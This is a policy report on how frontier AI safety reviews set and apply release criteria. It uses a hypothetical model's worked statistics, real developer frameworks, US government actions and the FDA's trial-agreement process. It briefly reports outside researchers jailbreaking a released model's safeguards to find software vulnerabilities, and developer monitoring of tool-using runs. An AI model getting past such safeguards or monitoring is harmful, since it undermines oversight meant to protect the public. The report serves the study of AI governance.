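# Stable criteria and changing reviewers in pre-deployment AI safety reviews

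## What a pre-deployment review decides and what can change during it

A pre-deployment review decides whether an AI developer may release a model, and under what conditions. Developers of the most advanced models usually run these reviews under a safety framework, a published document that states the criteria their models must meet and what the company will do if a model crosses a stated danger level. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR.

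All twelve frameworks include a plan for revision, so everyone involved expects the criteria to change. The people who apply them also change, as staff leave and governments reorganize their testing offices. It is difficult to revise the criteria based on what reviewers learn without gradually shifting them toward whatever answer somebody wants.

A review seldom ends in a plain yes or no. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A safeguard is any measure that reduces a model's risk, such as access limits, misuse filters or protection against theft. Verdicts also differ by type of danger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement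 Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity but "High", one level down, for biological and chemical capabilities.

### What goes into a review, and who conducts it

Reviewers first need to know what the model could help a malicious user do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three common ways to find out. The cheapest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, testers can check whether it removes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most expensive is to simulate a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.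 A weak model may need only the first test.

Next, testers try to get past the model's safeguards, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets the model or its filters to allow something they should block. The third ingredient is a written risk assessment. At OpenAI, staff write separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports, judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI publishes a version of this material in a "system card" for each major model.

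A reviewer here is anyone who judges the evidence. Most reviewers are the developer's employees, and the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep them separate from the teams building the model. Others work for government institutes, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and Britain's AI Security Institute. The rest work for outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo and the British institute, alongside the company's own much longer list of tests. Government testing in the United States is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models for it since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes making it compulsory.

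### Who can stop a release

In the United States and Britain, as of December 2026, the developer's own staff ordinarily decide whether to stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

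In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part.

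Ten days after the order, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events and the White House's unpublished testing framework as licensing in practice. That reading goes somewhat beyond the record, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But the episode does show that the government can take a released model off the market immediately. It is doubtful that the government could run a standing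 permit system this way. Lawyers writing in Just Security argued that courts would quickly obstruct one that had no basis in statute.

Britain's institute has less leverage. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing and warned that a British law could lose the country access to models built abroad. Even voluntary access is not assured. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. It had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

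### One review, from test plan to decision

Kestrel is a hypothetical model undergoing pre-deployment review. Its developer's safety framework contains a criterion, which is a stated condition that the model or its safeguards must meet. Under this criterion, a model may go on general release without extra safeguards only if it gives novices no meaningful help in carrying out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Real criteria are similar. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training.

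"Meaningful" must be defined by a number before anyone can test it. The framework sets a threshold, the level of a measured capability or risk at which the criterion requires action. For Kestrel, the threshold is a 15-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate.

The reviewers then write a test plan, which lists the tests for this one review with their methods and decision rules. They will recruit 400 volunteers without laboratory training and ask each to attempt a harmless stand-in for the procedure. Half will be allowed to use Kestrel and the internet, and the other half only the internet. A grader will watch a recording of each attempt and mark it as a success or a failure.

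A decision rule is a stated method for turning test results and their uncertainty into a pass or a fail. Kestrel's rule is that the model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) is below 15 points.

Of the 200 volunteers without Kestrel, 40 succeed (20%). Of the 200 with it, 48 do (24%). The estimated rise is 4 points, and its standard error is

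√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −4.1 to 12.1 points. Kestrel passes. The reviewers record the result in the risk assessment, and the company's leadership approves a general release.

Under the developer's decision rule, limited evidence counts against release. If the reviewers had recruited 200 volunteers in total and found the same two percentages, the interval would have reached 15.5 points and Kestrel would have failed. A rule based only on the 4-point estimate would have passed Kestrel with either sample size.

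If the outcome had been a fail, the developer could still have added safeguards, had testers attack them, and asked its leadership to approve a release based on the test results.

### Five ways to flip the verdict

Any one of the changes in the table would turn Kestrel's pass into a fail if it happened before the release and everything else stayed the same.

| What changes | How it changes | Successes without Kestrel | Successes with Kestrel | Rise in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
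|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original review | 40 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 4 (−4.1 to 12.1) | Pass |
| Text of the criterion | The threshold falls from 15 points to 10 | 40 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 4 (−4.1 to 12.1) | Fail |
| Interpretation | "Carrying out" the procedure now covers attempts with one minor error | 50 of 200 | 76 of 200 | 13 (4.0 to 22.0) | Fail |
| Test | A new trial uses Kestrel with better prompts and specialist software | 40 of 200 | 72 of 200 | 16 (7.3 to 24.7) | Fail |
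| Evidence | Results arrive from a second trial that the plan had always included | 78 of 400 | 118 of 400 | 10 (4.1 to 15.9) | Fail |
| Reviewer | A new grader marks the same recordings under the same instructions | 40 of 200 | 62 of 200 | 11 (2.5 to 19.5) | Fail |

The flip caused by new evidence is the easiest to defend. The reviewers committed to the second trial before they knew its result, and they now know more about Kestrel than they did. In August 2026, OpenAI's review of its model Astra also changed its finding after new evidence, without changing the threshold it applied. The company's framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that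 it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. By September 1, after further evaluations, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

A new test can be just as legitimate if the old one measured the wrong thing. If Kestrel's users will have the specialist software, a trial without it understates the danger. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and so to fixing this sort of mistake. But a reviewer who dislikes a result can nearly always find some fault in the test that produced it. It helps to ask whether the reviewer would have raised the same fault if the result had gone the other way.

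Changes of interpretation are harder to judge. There is a good argument for the broader reading of "carrying out", because someone who makes one minor error may still end up with something dangerous. But the reviewers could have made that argument before anyone counted the successes. Once they know the totals under both readings, an outsider can't tell whether they are honestly choosing between readings or choosing a verdict.

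Lowering the threshold to 10 points is a material change, which here means a change to a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. The change would be legitimate if experts had learned that a 10-point rise already makes a serious attack much more likely, and if the developer published that reason and decided whether the new threshold applies to models already under review. Without such a reason, the change is illegitimate even though it makes the rule stricter.

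A change of reviewer alone never justifies reversing a decision. Kestrel is the same model, and nobody has learned anything new about it. The new grader found 14 more successes among the volunteers who used Kestrel, so both graders should recheck the recordings on which they disagree. If the first grader missed something, the correction counts as new evidence, and the reviewers should record it that way.

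Real disputes tend to mix these together. When the government acted against Fable 5, it had new evidence, a report from Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The deciding reviewer was also new, since officials had taken over a judgment that Anthropic had already made. Neither side had a public criterion to point to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and conceded that the industry has no common standard for how serious a jailbreak is. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the verdict had changed for a good reason.

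### Criteria that move too easily, and criteria that do not move

Reviews can go wrong in two ways. In the first, someone changes the criteria to get the result they want. For example, a developer with a launch date may loosen a threshold that its model is about to cross. This can lead to a false pass, a decision that a model meets a criterion when it does not, or when it does so only because the developer has loosened the criterion. The developer collects the revenue, while most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

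Tightening criteria to order also happens, and it is easy to mistake for caution. It harms the developer and everyone else who relied on the old criteria, meaning that they acted because they expected those criteria to hold. A developer may have paid for a training run, for example, or a hospital may have built its software around a model. The Fable 5 suspension gives some idea of the scale of the harm, whatever its motive. The public lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and organizations using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems lost access to that as well. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret criteria to hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. This is a hypothetical, but the present arrangement would make such favoritism hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*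 (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch an error. It proposes that independent research centers assess the models.

The other way to fail is to keep a criterion after evidence has shown it to be wrong. If it is too lax, the public again carries the risk. OpenAI came close to describing this situation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. To fix this, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated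 that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A developer can put off such delays and expenses by leaving its framework as it is.

A criterion that stays too strict mostly hurts users. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would also block more harmless requests during routine programming. That tradeoff may have been reasonable in June. But if it turns out that any older model will fulfill the blocked requests, the filter will keep disrupting programmers' work while adding very little protection, and programmers have no say in when it changes.

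## Writing criteria that different reviewers apply in the same way

The effect of changing reviewers depends largely on how the criteria are worded. Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because it fixes in advance how fast drivers may go. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because it states the aim and leaves a judge to decide what was reasonable on a wet road at night. Kestrel's original criterion, that the model must give novices no "meaningful" help, was a standard. It became a rule when the developer set a limit of 15 percentage points.

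Two reviewers who apply a rule to the same results should reach the same verdict, and the developer can predict it. Outsiders can also see when somebody has broken the rule. But a developer can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. For instance, it might test the model with low-effort prompts and report a low score that is accurate but useless. A rule can also go out of date, as a list of hacking tasks does when attackers change their methods. A standard works better in both cases because a reviewer can refuse to credit such a test or can take the new methods into account. However, the next reviewer may in good faith interpret the same standard differently, and one who wants a particular verdict can usually find an interpretation that permits it.

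### Anthropic's move from rules to standards

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's first framework matched each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The framework also set exact testing rules. Staff had to run specified tests every three months and leave a sixfold buffer of scale between the current model and the threshold.

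In its log of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of these rules by October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified tasks with ones it considered better, which the text arguably did not allow. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and that the extra three days had produced better tests.

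Anthropic then relaxed the rules. According to the changelog in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed buffer and stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Instead, staff had to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic had good reasons for the change, since the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and a preset test could miss a new danger or be stricter than the danger warranted. But it could list its lapses so plainly only because the earlier rules were exact. Reviewers can check the dates to see whether a test was three days late, but they can argue indefinitely about whether a model is sufficiently far from a threshold.

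Safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following specific design rules, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this approach did not push companies to assess whether the whole system was safe. The safety case emerged as an alternative. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for AI, but they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works and that critics think it gives false assurance. Safety cases help consistency mainly by splitting one large judgment into separate claims, so reviewers who disagree can at least identify which claim they disagree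 about.

Anthropic now recommends that developers of dangerous models across the industry make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. The company had found lists of required controls "overly rigid". It concedes that one actor's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and its preferred remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Developers would then not each apply their own standard, though a third party's staff will also change.

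### What the current thresholds leave to judgment

Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) state most of their thresholds as standards. In the wordings below, a "zero-day" exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and "uplift" is the extra help a model gives.

| Developer and danger | Wording | What the reviewer has to decide |
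|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | How much help is significant (an undergraduate science degree is the example of a basic background) |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Whether a substitution that nobody has tried would be complete (the cost must be within a factor of 5) |
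| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Can develop working zero-day exploits, whatever their severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems are "many", and which ones count as hardened |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | How much uplift is sufficient, and how to estimate the harm that would follow |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | What counts as a team's work, and whether a person who only checks it is still doing part of it |

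OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its framework. When the current version came out, a critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the lower cybersecurity threshold, High, was vague and depended on whether a model was "automating" attacks. A model could help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. A reviewer who applied the word "automating" literally would pass such a model, but one who considered the threshold's purpose would not.

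Reviewers can interpret a criterion differently even when it includes a number. Anthropic also treats its threshold for automated research as met if AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. In February 2026 the criterion was worded as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could refer either to the models' capabilities or to the researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant capabilities. It now gives an example in which models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together. Doubled progress then means two such years in one, an 81-fold improvement, though a hasty reviewer might have doubled nine and got 18. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. The company remarked that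 the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

A developer can uncover all these questions before it adopts a criterion by trying the wording on cases. It can make up half a dozen hypothetical models, most of them borderline, and ask several people who did not write the criterion to apply it to each model independently. Where they disagree, the developer can amend the wording or publish the agreed answer beside it as a worked example.

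The vaguest wording in a criterion is usually in the test of whether safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates this test from the threshold at which a model's abilities call for safeguards. Developers have worked much harder on the threshold. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable level" of remaining risk and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For each dangerous capability, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model, but a model may also go ahead if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because rivals protect similar models no better. The recommended level is therefore only a starting point for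 the reviewer. A commentary on the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of its changes but objected that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

Definitions can also differ inside one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal obligations such as those under the EU's AI Act, warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses the phrase in its plain meaning in its main policy and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. This is fine as long as each criterion names the definition that applies. Otherwise a lawyer and an engineer reviewing the same model could reach opposite answers without realizing that they used different definitions.

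When a criterion has to be worded broadly, a developer can still decide in advance what to do if reviewers are unsure whether a model meets it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but it admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, much like the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra in August before it knew whether the model was at the Critical level. Reviewers who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold may still agree that they cannot rule it out, so such a default makes the verdict depend less on who is reviewing.

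### A threshold of 20% and a score of 16%

Even a clear threshold needs a decision rule. Suppose Kestrel's framework also has a cybersecurity criterion, with a threshold of 20% success on simulated break-ins, and Kestrel completes 8 of 50 tasks. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it passes. One passes it because 16% is less than 20%. The other replies that 50 tasks is a small sample and that Kestrel's true success rate, the one it would show on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, could well be above 20%.

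The Wilson interval is a type of confidence interval that works well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For Kestrel, this comes to (0.198 ± 0.109) / 1.077, or about 8% to 29%. The threshold lies inside the interval, so the data alone are not enough to determine which reviewer is right. The table compares three decision rules that the developer could have chosen beforehand.

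| Decision rule | Successes that pass, out of 50 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | If it is 20% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval must be below 20% | 4 or fewer | 43% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| The estimate must be below 20% | 9 or fewer | 98% | 44% | 4% |
| The model fails only if the lower end is above 20% | 15 or fewer | Over 99% | 97% | 57% |

With 8 successes, Kestrel fails under the strictest rule and passes under the other two. The most lenient rule would pass a model with a true rate of 30%, well over the threshold, more than half the time. A developer could still make that pass sound respectable by announcing that it found no statistically significant evidence of a dangerous capability. The strictest rule almost never passes such a model, but it fails more than half of the models whose true rate is only 10%.

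Using more tasks would make a model below the threshold more likely to pass without increasing the risk to the public. With 200 tasks, the strictest rule allows up to 28 successes. A model with a true rate of 10% then passes about 97% of the time, while one at the threshold still passes only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 50 break-ins are ten problems in five versions each, the true uncertainty is probably much greater than the formula gives.

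Choosing between these rules means deciding whether a false pass or a needless delay is the worse mistake. The developer should make that decision, which statistics cannot settle, rather than leave it to whichever reviewer is on duty when the results arrive. The criterion should state the decision, along with what counts as a success, how many attempts the model gets at each task, and whether anyone may rerun the test.

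### Fixed limits and shifting baselines

In some industries the threshold is a fixed limit on harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, which still leaves the hundredfold range between them to judgment.

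AI developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as the attackers a model might help, and that safeguards are hard to calibrate when they aren't tied to a particular harm. A numerical risk limit would be easy to write but hard to check. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that requires a system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below 1 in 10 million per year. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, from observation alone, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Reviewers would have to rely on models of how attacks unfold, and would disagree about those models instead.

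Developers also have to choose between comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as the world as it was in 2023, and measuring its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from tools people already have, including rivals' models. The Frontier Model Forum describes drawbacks to both. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. Measuring marginal risk reflects current conditions but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

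Kestrel's biology limit is a 15-point rise in success rate over novices who have only the internet. Suppose its developer replaced this with a limit of 3 points over the best model already on the market. Eight successive models, from any mix of companies, could each add 2 points and pass, together raising novices' success rate by 16 points, which the original limit was meant to prevent. A rival could also exceed the original limit in one step by releasing an unprotected model that gives a 20-point rise. Kestrel would then add nothing and pass, although neither Kestrel nor the text of its criterion had changed.

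European transport regulation also uses a moving baseline. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well if each generation of trains is safer than the last, because the requirement then tightens over time. AI models are becoming more capable of causing harm, so the same principle could loosen the criteria with every release.

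Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use both a fixed baseline and one based on other developers' models. When Google DeepMind measures uplift from misuse, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are just as capable and less protected. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It may also argue that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must agree to the decision along with the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who normally approve it alone. The company must still acknowledge any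 risk that is significant in absolute terms.

OpenAI has a similar exception. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company has released a comparable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

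Treating the shifting baseline as a declared exception seems better than mixing it into the ordinary judgment, as Google DeepMind does. With a declared exception, reviewers have to state the fixed comparison every time, and readers can see how much of the decision depends on what rivals have done. Reviewers still need evidence about rivals, which is often poor. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them, but it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

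A limit shared by all developers would ease the competitive problem. OpenAI has proposed one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limit would move as people become more capable and as confidence in safety improves. The proposal doesn't set the exact threshold, and somebody would have to judge when confidence had improved, a standard as broad as any in the current frameworks.

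### Published and secret criteria

People can rely on a criterion only if they know what it is. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied what happens when companies do not know what a regulator will want. Using approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States, she found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer under review than those that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that such a delay costs upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but they were meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines.

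The FDA did not choose at random which devices to write guidelines for. It may have written them for device types its reviewers already understood, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Stern also measured speed, and faster approvals are not necessarily more accurate. Still, her results suggest that pioneers wait partly because reviewers are working out what evidence they want. An AI developer whose model is the first to reach a threshold is in much the same position, as OpenAI was when it designated Astra its first Critical model.

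The US government has so far kept its criteria secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the June 2026 executive order uses a classified benchmark to identify "covered frontier models" but gives no public definition of them. There are also no established criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive these models early. On August 3 an official confirmed that the administration had finalized the voluntary testing framework that followed the order and would discuss it with industry partners the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that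 the National Institute of Standards and Technology write them.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a published set of hacking tasks would tell foreign governments which attacks American officials worry about, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But this argument is much stronger for the test questions than for the criteria. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the threshold, the decision rule and the official who decides, while keeping the tasks classified, just as schools publish a syllabus and a pass mark but not the exam. If even the threshold is too sensitive, the government could deposit a dated copy with an inspector general or a congressional committee, who could later check that officials had applied the same threshold to every company. Developers that lose a decision and members of the public who think one was too lenient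 currently have no published criteria to hold the government to.

### Three bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals for federal AI legislation, none of which was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far the government would have to define what counts as safe enough.

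Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Presumably, developers would keep writing most of the criteria, and the regulator would step in when it judged a model dangerous. A company could be sure that its model met its own framework and still not know whether the government would block it, unless the regulator chose to publish guidance.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that must approve or reject each model has to decide what qualifies for approval, so this bill seems the most likely to produce detailed criteria. Until those criteria existed, the first applicants would be in the same position as Stern's pioneers.

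The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Through liability cases, courts would help set the criteria, but only after someone had been harmed. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To apply such a limit consistently, officials would need an agreed measure of the rate of AI progress, a quantity Anthropic has had to redefine twice this year. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

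None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still have to meet a stricter criterion in California or another state.

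## Agreeing the tests with the developer before they start

A developer that knows the criteria can still run an expensive test and then have reviewers reject the test's design. Drug companies have had this problem with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. The trials needed for approval can take years, and before 1997 the FDA sometimes changed its advice about what a trial had to show while the company was still running it. Amarin's *Complaint*, from the drug company's 2015 lawsuit against the FDA, calls this "moving target syndrome". Congress responded in 1997 with the Special Protocol Assessment, a written agreement on trial design that a company and the FDA make before the trial starts.

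### From the first meeting to the letter

*Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the FDA's guidance for companies, describes the procedure. The company normally begins by meeting the reviewers, often after its mid-stage trials, to explain how the planned trial fits into the drug's development and identify the points it wants settled. The FDA must grant this meeting if the company makes a reasonable written request.

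The company then submits a complete plan for one trial, including the statistical analysis, and asks the FDA specific questions, such as whether the dose and the main endpoint (the outcome used to judge the drug) are acceptable. It has to justify anything unusual. A clinical trial that has already started screening patients does not qualify.

The FDA aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days. Its reviewers concentrate on the features that could decide approval and do not check every line, though they will raise a serious problem even if the company did not ask about it. They can take longer when they need outside advice, but they should tell the company before the 45 days are up and give the reason and a new date. If the company sends revisions that the FDA did not ask for, the agency ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period for the revised plan.

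The process ends with a letter that records where the two sides agree and disagree. An agreement binds the division that reviews the drug, so it still applies if the division gets a new director. If there is no agreement, the company can revise and resubmit the plan, ask for another meeting, or run the trial anyway and argue from the results.

### When the FDA may withdraw its agreement

Once testing has begun, the law allows a change only if the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since then. The issue must be essential to judging whether the drug is safe or works. The FDA gives four examples, and the table pairs each with a possible equivalent for Kestrel, the hypothetical model whose developer is testing how much it helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure.

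| The FDA's example | A possible equivalent for Kestrel |
|---|---|
| New data cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients | Experts discover that success at the harmless stand-in says little about success at the real procedure |
| Safety concerns arise about the drug or others in its class | Outside researchers get past the safeguards of Kestrel or a closely related model |
| Scientists and the FDA come to diagnose or manage the disease in a very different way | New software lets novices skip the step they used to find hardest |
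| The company gave false information or left out relevant facts | The developer supplied a weaker version of Kestrel for testing |

The list is not exhaustive. Somebody must identify the issue after the trial starts, but the evidence behind it need not be new, because the FDA states that a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge can be enough. A new director could therefore reread data that a predecessor had found adequate and withdraw the agreement. The agency has also made a promise with a narrower exception, in a letter connected with the fees it charges companies. It says it will not change its position unless "public health concerns unrecognized at the time" have become evident. That wording seems to rule out a change based on a concern that the earlier reviewers had considered and accepted.

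Before rescinding an agreement, the director writes to the company with the reasons and offers a meeting, where the company can present data in reply. The FDA may also consult outside experts. If the director still decides to rescind, a second letter sets out the data behind the decision. The company is then entitled to a meeting with the director, even if it has already had one, and can appeal to more senior officials. The FDA also tries to find other agreements that the same issue could affect and to warn the companies involved.

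A company loses this protection if it changes the endpoint or the patient population without permission. The FDA is then no longer bound and judges the results as it would those of any other trial.

### What a 1% rescission rate means

From 1997 to 2016, the FDA's main drug center made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded less than 1% of them. Rosebraugh (2015), an FDA office director, told a court in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* that there had been ten rescissions among about 1,000 agreements in seven years. The two totals are oddly close given how much the periods differ in length, but rescission is rare on either count.

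The agreement covers the main features of the trial's design, so the FDA can still refuse the drug, without rescinding the agreement, if the results are weak or another part of the application is inadequate. Under the agency's guidance, an agreement does not guarantee approval, or even that the FDA will accept the application for review. Investors can misread it as a promise of approval, as a federal judge did. The U.S. District Court (2015) that heard Amarin's lawsuit wrote that the FDA "must approve" a drug if the company follows the agreed procedure and the drug meets the agreed benchmarks.

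The rate is also a share of all agreements, including any whose trials failed or never finished, which the FDA had little reason to rescind. Suppose that only 200 of 1,000 agreements led to a successful trial and an application, and that all ten rescissions were among them. A company in that group would then have faced a 5% chance of losing its agreement, compared with 1% across all agreements.

The rate also cannot show whether the FDA rescinds agreements when it should. The agency attributes the low rate to the care it takes before agreeing, but reluctance to admit mistakes would produce the same rate.

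### Amarin and the ANCHOR trial

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid derived from fish oil. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for adults with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted approval for people on statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, whose triglycerides were lower than that but still high (200 to 499 milligrams per deciliter).

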